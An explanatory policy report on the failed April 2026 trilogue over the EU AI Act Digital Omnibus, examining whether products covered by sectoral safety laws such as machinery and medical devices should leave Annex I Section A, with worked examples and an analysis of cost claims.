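Parliament's narrower test for safety components would still have covered the stop function, which the robot needs in order to comply with EU safety law. It would not have covered software that only schedules the robot's maintenance, as long as a failure created no direct danger.

| What the law would require | Unamended Act | Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the AI | Articles 8 to 15, directly | The relevant requirements of Articles 8 to 15, as part of the Machinery Regulation |
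| Outside assessment | Machinery notified body, with the AI Act's powers to examine data and the model | Machinery notified body, with its powers under machinery law |
| Quality management | Article 17 of the AI Act, combined with any existing system | Only what machinery law requires |
| Serious incidents | Report under the AI Act, in addition to any duty under machinery law | Follow machinery law |
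| Duties of the factory | Assign competent supervisors, monitor the system, keep logs, inform workers | None under the AI Act; workplace safety law still applies |
| Penalties | AI Act fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Penalties that each member state sets for breaches of machinery law |

The engineering work would have been similar under both texts, because the maker would have needed good training images, a log and a way for people to intervene under either one. The biggest changes would have been to the rules around the machine, including the factory's own duties and the notified body's right to look at the data. The factory's duties matter because a stop function that works well in the maker's tests can still perform badly in a dusty hall where nobody watches for errors.

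### An AI diagnostic tool

Unlike the robot's AI, software that looks for signs of cancer in medical scans is itself the product. The Medical Devices Regulation requires an outside assessment for most diagnostic software, so such a tool is normally high-risk unless it falls in the lowest risk class.

Under the unamended Act, the notified body that examines the tool's clinical performance would also check compliance with Articles 8 to 15. The maker already has a quality system and a risk management process to build on. Device makers already report injuries under medical device law, so the AI Act avoids some duplication by requiring them to report only breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act adds more to the maker's duties on data, requiring it to examine its training scans for bias. A tool trained mostly on scans from one group of patients may miss tumours in another.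 The hospital, as deployer, must assign competent staff to oversee the tool.

IPN explains that under Parliament's text, the assessment under medical device law would have become the main route to market. The safeguard would have preserved the data requirements, but not the hospital's duties under the AI Act. Five days before the plenary vote, the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) asked legislators to keep medical devices in Section A.

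Software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first may be both a medical device and a stand-alone high-risk use listed in Annex III. The Commission had proposed that makers of such systems follow the sectoral assessment procedure. Parliament deleted that clause along with the rest of the Commission's rewrite of Article 43(3), and did not specify in its version of Article 2(2) whether the Annex III duties would still apply in full. A maker could therefore have argued that only medical device law applied to its tool, and a regulator could have disagreed.

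### Why the Council kept both lists

The Council's mandate did not change Annex I. In the European Commission's side-by-side comparison of the negotiating texts, the Council's column is blank next to Parliament's proposed deletion of Section A. Conventus Law reports that the Council resisted renegotiating the balance between the AI Act and the sectoral laws and would discuss only technical adjustments.

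Time was one likely reason. Denmark had written in February that a targeted extension of deadlines "should remain the main objective of the omnibus". The Cypriot presidency, in the press release that EACCNY reproduces, stressed that it had worked urgently so that the Act could apply on time. The Commission's Omnibus proposal left all twelve laws in Section A and, as Inside Privacy notes, contained other amendments to reduce friction between them and the AI Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the two medical device laws to Section B, but in a separate revision of the medical device rules. To accept Parliament's amendment, the governments would have had to examine its effect on a dozen industries within a few weeks.

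The Council also had substantive reasons to be cautious. With Section A in place, the same requirements apply to AI in a lift, a toy and a surgical robot. Under Parliament's text, the Commission could have adapted them separately in twelve laws, and they might have diverged. The new power was also broader than the dispute required, because the Commission could have used it to update essential requirements for technical progress or emerging risks in general, including risks unrelated to AI. The governments had just refused to let the Commission decide when the high-risk rules would start, so few of them probably wanted to give it this power as well.

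Germany, the EU's largest member state and home to a large machinery industry, backed Parliament's approach. Cyprus therefore had to defend a position in the trilogue that Germany did not share.

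## What happened in the twelve hours of talks?

The talks of 28 April failed because Parliament's negotiators turned down a six-part offer from Cyprus. The offer would have reduced the overlap between the AI Act and product safety laws, but it left all those laws in Section A, where the Act's requirements apply directly. The most detailed account comes from the Council's General Secretariat, which set out the offer for the member states' ambassadors in a note of 30 April 2026. The ambassadors had to use this note to decide what to offer next, so the secretariat had good reason to reproduce the texts accurately. But the secretariat worked for the Council, one of the two sides, and its description of the offer as "very generous" was that side's opinion.

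### The mandate of 22 April

Parliament and the Council had held their first political trilogue on 26 March, shortly after the plenary vote. They set out their priorities and left the drafting to officials, who by 17 April had agreed on most of the text but not on Annex I. *AI omnibus* (2026), a report by the German news service Table.Media, described an unofficial paper in which Parliament's negotiators argued their case on industrial AI. They considered the Council's new proposal insufficient. Several governments strongly opposed merging the two sections of the annex, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 define their 'red lines' for negotiations with European Parliament*.

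Cyprus then drafted a revised mandate. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 21 April that it contained four options for how the Council could move towards Parliament's position on industrial AI, each going further than the last. The ambassadors discussed the draft in Coreper the next day. According to the Council's secretariat, there was "near unanimous opposition" to moving all or even some of the sectoral laws to Section B. The ambassadors did allow Cyprus to make concessions on duplicated requirements, and gave it some flexibility on the nudification ban, the AI Office, the marking of AI-generated content and the deadline for national regulatory sandboxes.

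Table.Media reported on 23 April that the governments had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were deliberately heading for open conflict with Parliament. That fits their refusal to move laws but overstates how rigid the mandate was, since Cyprus used it six days later to offer a narrower definition of high-risk AI in products. For this item, the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2026), the official minutes, notes only that the committee prepared the trilogue. The description of the opposition as nearly unanimous therefore comes from the presidency alone, and there is no public count of the ambassadors' positions.

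Cyprus could thus change how the AI Act applied to robots, but it needed a new mandate to stop the Act from applying to them directly.

### Germany's divided coalition

Germany had wanted substantial changes from the start. In autumn 2025, before the Commission published its proposal, Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government sent Brussels more than ten pages of requests for revising the EU's digital laws, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. On 19 April 2026, at the Hannover Messe, an annual industrial fair, Merz himself promised to push "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", as Rinke and Burger (2026) reported in *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. He argued that AI would make industry more efficient and cut its costs.

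Merz leads the Christian Democrats (CDU), who belong to the EPP, as does Parliament's co-rapporteur, Arba Kokalari. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen is also a Christian Democrat. On 27 April, the day before the trilogue, she met leading German conservatives in Berlin to discuss EU rules they consider a burden on business. *Von der Leyen plays down deregulation clash with German conservatives* (Nöstlinger and Buchsteiner, 2026) reports that both sides played down their differences in public, while Merz's bloc privately pressed her to cut regulation.

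Merz's coalition partner, the Social Democratic Party (SPD), was working against him. Also on the day before the trilogue, its group in the German parliament sent Brussels a letter titled "VERY URGENT! Trilogue on AI Digital Omnibus". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises the letter based on a report by the news site Euractiv. The Social Democrats asked lawmakers to oppose any weakening of the Act's common rules for all sectors. They warned that the changes would create inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and would help foreign companies more than European ones.

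It is unclear who received the letter. The Future of Life Institute describes the recipients as the party's own members of the European Parliament, while CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* describes them as German members in general. If only Social Democrats received it, the letter probably changed few minds, because their group already had doubts about the exemption. Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat, warned that a complete move would break the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", Bracy reports, and wanted to look for alternatives with the Council.

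The German government still argued for an exemption in the Council despite the split. At an informal meeting of ministers in Cyprus on 30 April, Markus Richter, a state secretary in the German digital ministry, recommended moving the rules for industrial products out of Section A and leaving the rest there, according to Agence Europe. Parliament wanted to go further and move all twelve laws.

### The Cypriot offer

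The talks began at 11:00 GMT (1 p.m. in Brussels), according to *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026). *AI Omnibus deal looks close, with one open question*, a post by the compliance software seller iubenda, places them in Strasbourg, while other reports place them in Brussels. Many observers expected this to be the last session, and iubenda wrote that a deal was in sight.

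Parliament demanded that the Council move sectoral laws from Section A to Section B. The secretariat refers to a transfer of "all or some" of them, which suggests that Parliament's team was prepared to discuss fewer than twelve. Cyprus answered with six changes that would have left the annex alone:

- The Commission could limit individual requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act where a product's own law protects people at least as well. It would do this through implementing acts, which are Commission rules on how to apply a law. If it found machinery law's rule on recording data as protective as the AI Act's rule on logs, for example, a robot maker might have to follow only the machinery rule.
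- The Commission would publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the AI Act's procedures with those of sectoral law.
- Providers would not have to identify risks that their system's intended purpose plainly does not pose. A robot maker could leave out fundamental rights that a stop function does not affect.
- Makers would keep whatever choice of conformity assessment their sectoral law gives them, including the option of relying on harmonised standards. A high-risk AI component would not in itself oblige them to use a notified body.
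- The Commission would ask the European standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a sectoral law together.
- Fewer AI systems in products would count as high-risk, because Cyprus would narrow both the definition of a safety component and the test in Article 6(1).

The last of these changes closely resembled one Parliament had requested in its own mandate. AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, with no bearing on safety, would no longer count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A camera that checks the colour of finished parts would normally be excluded, while one that stops a robot arm when a person approaches would still be covered. Cyprus also wanted to exclude products that need an outside assessment only because of something like radio interference, as long as the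 interference does not affect health, safety or cybersecurity.

According to the secretariat, there was a "brief moment" when Parliament seemed about to accept the offer. Parliament then told the Council that it was not sufficient.

Manufacturers would also have had reasons to find it insufficient. The first change depended on later Commission decisions, for which the draft set no deadline. A robot maker could not have known in April 2026 which of the AI Act's requirements would still apply to its product in August 2028. Parliament and the Council had objected to similar uncertainty in March, when they replaced the Commission's conditional start date with fixed ones. The mechanism also covered only Articles 9 to 15, so it would have left in place the Act's separate duty to have a quality management system and the duties of the factory using the robot. Parliament's amendment would have removed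 both.

The Council saw an advantage in the slower method because the Commission would have had to show, requirement by requirement, that sectoral law offered equivalent protection before limiting the AI Act. A move to Section B would have changed the position of all the products at once. Cyprus also argued that its method would avoid further delays to the harmonised standards.

### The nudification ban and the AI Office

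The negotiators made more progress on the ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They reached a preliminary agreement on a text that combined elements of both mandates. Under this text, providers could not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and that they had built without reasonable safeguards. A user would break the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

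Cyprus had made two concessions to Parliament since the ambassadors' meeting of 22 April. The ban on using such systems would also cover conduct that is already a crime under other EU laws. Cyprus also removed a clause from the binding articles that limited the ban to images that increase a person's nudity, and left the point to the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law.

The negotiators still had to define "intimate parts" in a recital. Brackets in the draft mark unsettled points, such as whether breasts and buttocks had to be fully exposed. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated decisions, argued that the ban should not fail over technical definitions and that the consent of the person shown should be decisive, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*.

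Table.Media names the details of this ban and industrial AI as the two main points of contention. The secretariat's note suggests a much less serious dispute over the ban, since it records a preliminary agreement and only one outstanding question. The attached draft text supports that reading, because the two sides had written out nearly all of the ban and its exceptions.

The negotiators also left open the AI Office's powers, the extra time for existing generative AI systems to add markings, and the deadline for sandboxes. After the talks, Cyprus did not ask the ambassadors for more room to negotiate on any of these. A European source told Agence Europe that the two sides' positions on the AI Office and the sandboxes were not far apart.

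### The break at 2 a.m. and the days that followed

The talks broke down at around 2 a.m. on 29 April, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, whom Bracy cites. That was about thirteen hours after the start time Foo gives, so the "twelve hours" in most reports is either rounded or excludes breaks. A Cypriot official told Reuters, "It was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament."

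Later that day the presidency informed the ambassadors. The Council's *Summary Record* (2026) for 29 April lists the matter under "any other business" and gives no details of what the presidency told them.

Reports differed on when the talks would resume. People with direct knowledge of the negotiations told Reuters the next round would probably take place in two weeks, and Bertuzzi (2026) gave the same estimate in *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments*. heise online cited a Politico report that no date had been set. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė expected a wait of at least a few weeks because the Council first needed a new mandate. By 30 April, the secretariat was preparing the ambassadors for a third trilogue on 6 May, eight days after the second.

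### Who was to blame?

By the end of 29 April, the Greens and Kokalari had published opposing explanations for the failure. The table shows both alongside the Council's version, which comes mainly from the secretariat's note of 30 April.

| | Greens | Kokalari, for the EPP | Cyprus and the Council's secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why there was no deal | The EPP put exempting industry above everything else | The Council had yet to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules | Parliament found a "very generous" offer insufficient |
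| Who interrupted the talks | Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen proposed a two-week pause, after Kokalari had delayed for hours | Negotiators needed more time | Parliament proposed postponing the talks |
| Who stood behind the decision | Merz and von der Leyen gave orders, and the far right supplied the majority | Parliament, which had voted for a strong mandate | No one named |

According to both the Council's note and the Greens' account, the Council made concessions and Parliament's side wanted more. Kokalari was right that the Council would not move any of the laws, but the Council offered to remove some of the overlap. Whether the offer was enough depends on how much a manufacturer gains from leaving the Act's direct rules altogether.

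Both versions of the interruption can be true. Virkkunen may have suggested a pause in the room before Parliament's team took up the idea and formally asked the Council for it. The note confirms only the formal request. The claims that Kokalari delayed for hours and that Virkkunen was not an honest broker come from *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), a press release from Greens/EFA, which lost the argument that night. Virkkunen said publicly that she wanted a quick agreement, but not at the expense of good legislation. On 5 May she told reporters she was "very confident" of a solution.

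There is much less evidence for the alleged orders from Merz and von der Leyen. Merz had publicly demanded the same exemption nine days earlier, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, accused him of holding the EU's legislative process hostage. But the public demand does not show that Merz instructed negotiators. The Berlin meeting is even weaker evidence, because Nöstlinger and Buchsteiner describe German conservatives putting pressure on von der Leyen but do not mention her passing anything on to Kokalari.

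### The "alternative majority"

The Greens' charge about the far right refers to what people in Brussels call an alternative majority. The EPP is the largest group in the European Parliament but needs other groups' votes to pass anything. It has traditionally worked with the Social Democrats and the liberals of Renew. In an alternative majority, it wins instead with the European Conservatives and Reformers (ECR) and groups further to the right, and can do without the Social Democrats.

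When the groups' negotiators disagree in a trilogue, the number of seats behind each position matters most in practice, because the plenary must later approve the deal. If the EPP and the groups to its right have a majority, they can continue or stop the talks over the objections of the Social Democrats and the Greens.

Such a majority on industrial AI was plausible. In February, Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* described the EPP, Renew and the ECR as together close to a majority. All three wanted lighter rules for industry, but they differed on how far to go. The EPP wanted to move every industrial sector to a lighter regime, while the ECR wanted relief for systems unrelated to safety.

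The Greens did not publish a list of the groups that supported the pause. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for them in the civil liberties committee, blamed "part of Renew" as well as the EPP and the far right. Renew was divided. Its co-rapporteur, Michael McNamara, had warned in an earlier interview that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying", according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026).

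Close to four-fifths of all members, including many outside the right, had voted for the mandate containing the demand, so it did not come from an alternative majority alone. But they voted on a whole package, and some supported it despite the product rules. On 28 April the team had to decide whether to settle for less than the mandate. The Greens showed they were willing to, and Benifei was at least open to alternatives. Kokalari held out for more, and if the Greens' account is correct, she had enough seats behind her to do so.

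### Which governments stood where

Agence Europe names Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the governments that opposed Parliament's amendment. At the ministers' meeting of 30 April, the Spanish digital minister, Óscar López, described his country's position as "simplification, but not deregulation".

Germany is the only government known by name to have argued at this stage for moving laws to Section B. Foo's sources said "some countries" wanted industries with their own safety rules exempted, so Germany may have had allies, but only a few if the secretariat's description of the 22 April meeting is accurate. The other governments' positions are not public, and Germany was far from the qualified majority it would have needed to change the Council's position.

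### A new mandate for Cyprus

After the talks, Cyprus asked the ambassadors to approve its six-part offer and to choose how much further it could go if necessary. Option A added nothing. Option B gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to decide which requirements to limit, and also let it limit the quality management duty. Option C extended this power to Articles 17 to 25, which contain most of the provider's other duties. Options B and C addressed the main gaps in the 28 April offer, its lack of a deadline and its narrow coverage, without moving any law.

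Option D was to move only the Machinery Regulation to Section B. This would have given Germany's machinery makers what Merz had promised them in Hanover, while leaving medical devices, toys and the rest of Section A where they were. On 22 April the ambassadors had opposed even a partial transfer, and Cyprus was now asking them to reconsider before the trilogue on 6 May.

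## Should products with their own safety laws be exempt from the AI Act?

Machinery and medical device laws already covered much of what the AI Act requires on risk management, documentation and testing, so manufacturers had a fair complaint about duplicated work. Those laws covered far less on training data, human oversight and attacks on AI models. Supporters of Parliament's amendment argued that it was not an exemption, because the product safety laws would take over the AI requirements. Opponents doubted that the requirements would survive the transfer.

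### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers mainly complained about having to satisfy two laws for one product. A Siemens spokesperson told Politico that the reform had to deliver on its promise of "stopping double regulation", Bracy reports. Hartmut Rauen of the VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, made the same complaint in PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. In March, 48 industry associations asked legislators in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) to move products with their own safety frameworks to Section B. The signatories included MedTech Europe and COCIR, which represent medical technology companies, and Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers.

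Industry sometimes overstated the duplication by describing the combined procedure of Article 43(3) as two assessments. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), which answered critics of the amendment, made the better argument that the procedure does not let a manufacturer drop an AI Act requirement that sectoral law already covers.

The two laws also use different concepts. If a company retrains its cancer-detection software on new scans and sends hospitals an update, it has to decide whether this is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and whether it is a "significant change" under medical device law, and the answers may differ. DIGITALEUROPE saw another conflict in how the laws treat risk, because the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while medical device law accepts risks that the clinical benefit justifies. But Article 9(5) of the AI Act also lets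 providers leave a remaining risk that they judge acceptable, so this conflict is smaller than it sounds.

Some researchers agreed with industry about the problem. The law professor Philipp Hacker had found the AI Act "insufficiently coordinated" with sectoral laws, according to heise online's *AI regulation*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study he co-wrote, recommended treating Section A products more like those in Section B. A policy brief on the same research, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), reported that companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, such as the AI Act and the laws on medical devices and machinery. The research drew on 15 interviews, which can identify problems companies face but not how many companies face them.

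Industry also argued that the authorities who already supervise a product understand it best. The German AI Association, in KIBV (2026), favoured relying on established sectoral authorities that have the expertise and mandate to assess AI. Opponents replied that AI fails in similar ways in very different products. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), a comparison of the Section A laws by a joint venture of German testing companies, gives the example of badly chosen training data, which can cause harm in a medical device, a lift or a toy. Making a robot safe requires knowing both how fast its arm can stop and that its model may miss a crouching worker. Under Section A, the machinery notified body was meant to check both the machine and its AI, once it had proved its competence in AI.

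According to TEAM-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, only about 20 of the 44 in its sector planned to seek designation under the AI Act. A device maker whose usual body was not among them would have had to switch to another or hire a second. DIGITALEUROPE said certification times had doubled, to between 12 and 24 months, when the EU last replaced its medical device rules. Moving those rules to Section B would have let all 44 bodies assess devices with AI. But it would not have given the other 24 or so any expertise in AI, and the postponement to August 2028 already gave them more time to acquire it.

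### The €31 billion estimate

After the talks failed, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told Bracy that legislators could still avoid "up to 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs". In the Q&A, her association described this sum as the burden of the "dual-track system" on 2.2 million European manufacturers over five years. It gave no calculation there but cited the study behind the Commission's original impact assessment of the AI Act.

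The €31 billion figure probably comes from a 2021 estimate of what the entire draft AI Act would cost the EU economy. Mueller published the estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a study for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. DIGITALEUROPE does not name him as its source for the figure, but the amount and the period match. On 7 May DIGITALEUROPE also cited his study for a different claim, that the Act would reduce AI investment by nearly 20 per cent. If his estimate is the source, the €31 billion includes the cost of rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which the dispute over Annex I did not affect.

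Mueller took his data from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) had led for the Commission. CEPS researchers wrote at the time, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), that his estimate "grossly exaggerates" the cost. They had calculated that compliance could raise the cost of a high-risk AI system by up to 17 per cent. Mueller had apparently applied that percentage to all AI investment between 2021 and 2025, although the researchers expected only about 10 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. The full 17 per cent also applied only to companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements.

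A tenth of €31 billion is about €3 billion over five years, and that covers high-risk AI of every kind. Duplicated rules for products would account for only part of that cost.

Mueller defended his figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The figure included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff called including this cost misleading because most companies that make AI already have such a system. That was true of medical device makers but not of all machinery makers.

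DIGITALEUROPE's own figures are also hard to reconcile. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. That is €16.5 billion over five years, about half the €31 billion in the title.

The origin of the estimates for a single company is clearer. The Commission's study put the cost for a small or medium-sized company at up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that. A 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute reached about €600,000 by adding more than €200,000 for outside certification, about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and managers' time. In March the industry associations presented these figures as the total costs of compliance. By May DIGITALEUROPE was calling up to €600,000 "duplicative", which would be true only if machinery law already required everything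 in the AI Act.

Bonefeld-Dahl also described a factory where production kept stopping at night because animals triggered the safety light barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could distinguish people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. The example shows that compliance work can deter a useful product. But a camera that mistakes a person for an animal could let a machine injure someone, so it also needs careful testing. Some of the work on the manufacturer's list, such as a data protection impact assessment, comes from data protection law, which Parliament's amendment would not have changed.

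### The case for keeping the direct rules

Legislators wrote most of the product safety laws without AI in mind. TÜV AI.Lab found AI-specific requirements in only one of the twelve laws, the Machinery Regulation. Conventional software usually follows fixed rules that an inspector can trace. With an AI model, a small change in the input, such as a worker wearing a reflective jacket, may cause a large error, and often nobody can explain why. Attackers can also manipulate the training data or design inputs that fool the model.

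DIGITALEUROPE replied that this finding described the law before the move, and that the Commission would add AI requirements to the sectoral laws afterwards. TÜV AI.Lab predicted that new sectoral rules would be ready in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest and would apply only in the early to mid-2030s, leaving a gap of five to ten years at best. DIGITALEUROPE objected that this forecast assumed new laws for each sector, whereas Parliament wanted the Commission to use delegated acts, which are faster. It expected the additional delay to be negligible.

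Both sides overlooked Parliament's safeguard articles, which did not depend on delegated acts. These articles made a complete gap unlikely for machinery and medical devices, though it was a real danger for toys and for the products covered by directives.

On 8 April, HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asked the negotiators to keep Section A. Its 32 signatories were an unusually broad group, including the consumer organisation BEUC, European associations of doctors and hospitals, digital rights groups and the testing industry. They wrongly warned that toys with AI safety components would lose their high-risk classification. Article 6(1) also applies to Section B, so the toys would have stayed high-risk but lost the direct requirements that normally follow. The signatories had better evidence on medical devices, for which official EU guidance acknowledges that sectoral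 law does not explicitly address AI-specific risks.

A week later, more than 40 civil society groups sent a second letter (EDRi, 2026). They counted thirteen delegated acts in Parliament's version, which they thought would complicate the law, and they objected to weaker protection of fundamental rights in medical AI. They wanted the institutions to reject the whole Omnibus, partly because the Commission had not assessed its impact. Rejection would have settled the Annex I dispute in their favour, but it would also have kept the August 2026 deadline even though the standards were not ready.

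Even if every requirement had been transferred, the twelve laws might have come to treat AI differently, as Brando Benifei feared. DIGITALEUROPE replied that Parliament had forbidden the Commission to go beyond the AI Act when adapting the requirements. This set a maximum but no clear minimum, so the Commission might still have required less of robots than of medical scanners. DIGITALEUROPE also pointed out that nobody considers AI in cars and aircraft, which were already in Section B, to be inconsistently regulated. This is weak evidence, because the high-risk rules had not yet started to apply to any product.

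The best evidence for Michael McNamara's warning about deregulation comes from the duties of those who use the products. DIGITALEUROPE promised that "all high-risk obligations remain", but the Section B model leaves out the duties of providers and deployers, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out for vehicles. Parliament's text would also have removed the factory's duties to supervise the robot and inform its workers.

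The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) warned in a letter to the federal labour minister on 23 March that people who work alongside machines would lose the AI Act's protection. It considered industry's campaign a pretext for weakening safety duties. Workplace safety law would still have protected these workers, but without the rules specific to AI.

Critics also worried about the effect on standards. Casovan (2026) reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI standards work at CEN and CENELEC, hoped to avoid structural changes because they "would invalidate some of the foundations we have been working on". Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act as an adviser to Benifei, also feared damage to the standards work. According to heise online, the TÜV Association, which represents German testing companies, worried that Europe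 would lose the chance to make its standards a global benchmark.

DIGITALEUROPE expected the general AI standards to cover only part of the Act's requirements and to suit medical technology badly. It wanted specialist committees to adapt them to each sector. Much of the engineering work, such as good methods for testing whether images are representative, would have remained useful under a different law, but the legal presumption that comes with a standard is tied to a specific law. This problem proved manageable for machinery. After the deal of 7 May, Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers that standards developed for the AI Act could serve under machinery law until specific ones were available.

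Both the testing companies and the manufacturers had money at stake. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that keeping Section A while standards were missing would guarantee the certification industry a stream of compulsory assessments, and TÜV AI.Lab belongs to companies that sell them. Doctors, hospitals and consumer groups had no comparable interest but reached the same conclusion as TÜV AI.Lab.

### Two products compared

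The table compares Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act with the two sectoral laws that cover the robot that stops when a person approaches and the software that looks for cancer in scans. It includes the gaps TÜV AI.Lab identified, the overlaps DIGITALEUROPE listed, and the general requirements of the two laws.

| AI Act requirement | Robot, under the Machinery Regulation | Cancer software, under the Medical Devices Regulation |
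|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Largely covered for health and safety, but not for fundamental rights | Largely covered for patient safety, but not for fundamental rights |
| Training and test data | Makers of some sensor-controlled machines must describe their data; no rule on representative data or bias | Clinical evaluation tests the finished product; no specific rule on training data or bias |
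| Technical documentation | Largely covered | Largely covered |
| Automatic logs | Covered for safety systems with self-evolving behaviour | No general duty |
| Information for users | Covered for safe operation; less on the model's accuracy | Largely covered, including performance and limitations |
| Human oversight | Partly covered: safe interaction, and the ability to correct self-evolving systems | Partly covered by rules on usability; nothing specific on excessive trust in AI |
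| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliability and tampering covered; no specific rule on attacks on AI models | Performance and IT security covered; no specific rule on attacks on AI models |

The Machinery Regulation would cover less AI in many factories than this comparison suggests, because its AI rules apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour and to autonomous mobile machines. TÜV AI.Lab notes that the rules do not cover models that finish learning before they go on sale, which are especially common in practice.

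Keeping machinery in Section A would not necessarily have closed that gap. If a stop function uses a finished model, machinery law may not require an outside assessment of the function, in which case the function is not high-risk under Article 6(1) either. A robot maker in that position would have had the same obligations whichever section machinery law was in. The dispute affected fewer machines than either side's examples suggested.

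Medical device law has no AI-specific rules, but it requires makers to show that their products work. Suppose 90 per cent of the test scans come from one group of patients, and the cancer software finds 94 per cent of tumours in that group but 70 per cent in everyone else. If the maker reports only the overall rate, about 92 per cent, the software may look good enough. A careful notified body would ask for separate results, because the device has to work for all the patients it is intended for. Under the AI Act, the maker would have to examine its data for this kind of bias even if the notified body didn't ask.

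For both products, the case for relief was strongest in risk management and documentation, where a company might do similar work twice. It was weakest for training data, because neither sectoral law has rules equivalent to the AI Act's.

### Options short of full exemption

By 17 April, Cyprus had drafted a package containing most of the middle options. Cyprus justified it in the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), warning that Parliament's amendment would leave whole sectors "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future.

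The package included a narrower definition of a safety component. VDMA supported this and wanted to add a test from machinery law, under which a part counts as a safety component only if the product could work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A narrower definition would have made little difference to medical software such as the cancer tool, which is high-risk because it is itself the regulated product.

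Joint guidance, which the European Commission had already promised for machinery, was the easiest option to agree on. Guidelines can explain how a robot maker can keep one risk file for both laws, but the maker must still meet every requirement. Joint standards could have let manufacturers use one set of tests for both laws, but writing them would have added work for standards bodies that were already behind schedule.

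On the plan to limit the AI Act requirement by requirement, VDMA objected that the Council would have little power to stop the implementing acts Cyprus had in mind. It preferred delegated acts, which the Council can block, but thought a general clause modelled on Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation would be better still. Under that clause, the AI Act would not apply to the extent that a more specific sectoral law covers the risks addressed in its Articles 9 to 15. Germany had proposed giving sectoral rules similar priority.

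VDMA's clause would have applied immediately, with no need for the Commission to compare the laws first. But it compared risks instead of requirements. Machinery law covers the risk that a robot injures someone, so a manufacturer could have argued that Article 10 no longer applied to its training images, even though machinery law has no rule on representative data. Cyprus's slower method avoided this problem by comparing individual requirements.

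The last option was to move only some laws. Machinery was a reasonable first choice because its law was the only one of the twelve with AI-specific rules. There was also an argument for moving medical devices, whose makers already face clinical evaluation and compulsory quality management, and the Commission had proposed this in December 2025. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for extending that proposal to machinery and radio equipment. A partial move would have left some overlap even for machinery makers, since a machine with wireless equipment might still have come under the direct rules through the Radio Equipment Directive.

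VDMA insisted that legislators move at least the Machinery Regulation. If they could not agree on a substantial simplification, VDMA preferred to keep the original provisions, because a halfway solution might "create even more confusion". Legislators agreed to move the regulation in the deal of 7 May.

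## What did the failure mean for the 2 August 2026 deadline?

The failed talks left 2 August 2026 as the date when the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring software, would start to apply. Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone that date, but their agreement had no legal effect until an amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. In the three months after the talks failed, companies had to decide how seriously to take a deadline that both institutions wanted to postpone.

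### The companies caught by the delay

The negotiators disagreed about AI in regulated products, whose makers already had until August 2027. The 2026 deadline mostly applied to other companies, which sold or used software for tasks such as scoring borrowers, pricing life insurance and marking exams. *The Digital AI Omnibus* (Angene, 2026), a note for employers from the law firm DLA Piper, lists the uses at work: recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation, monitoring, promotion and dismissal. Whether machinery law belonged in Section A or Section B made no difference to these companies, but the draft law that would give them sixteen extra months also contained the product rules.

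If the talks had continued into the autumn, a seller of hiring software would already have been subject to the rules, while a maker of surgical robots would still have had most of a year to prepare or to lobby for another amendment. Conventus Law warned companies that had changed their plans that the expected delay was "no longer a safe planning assumption".

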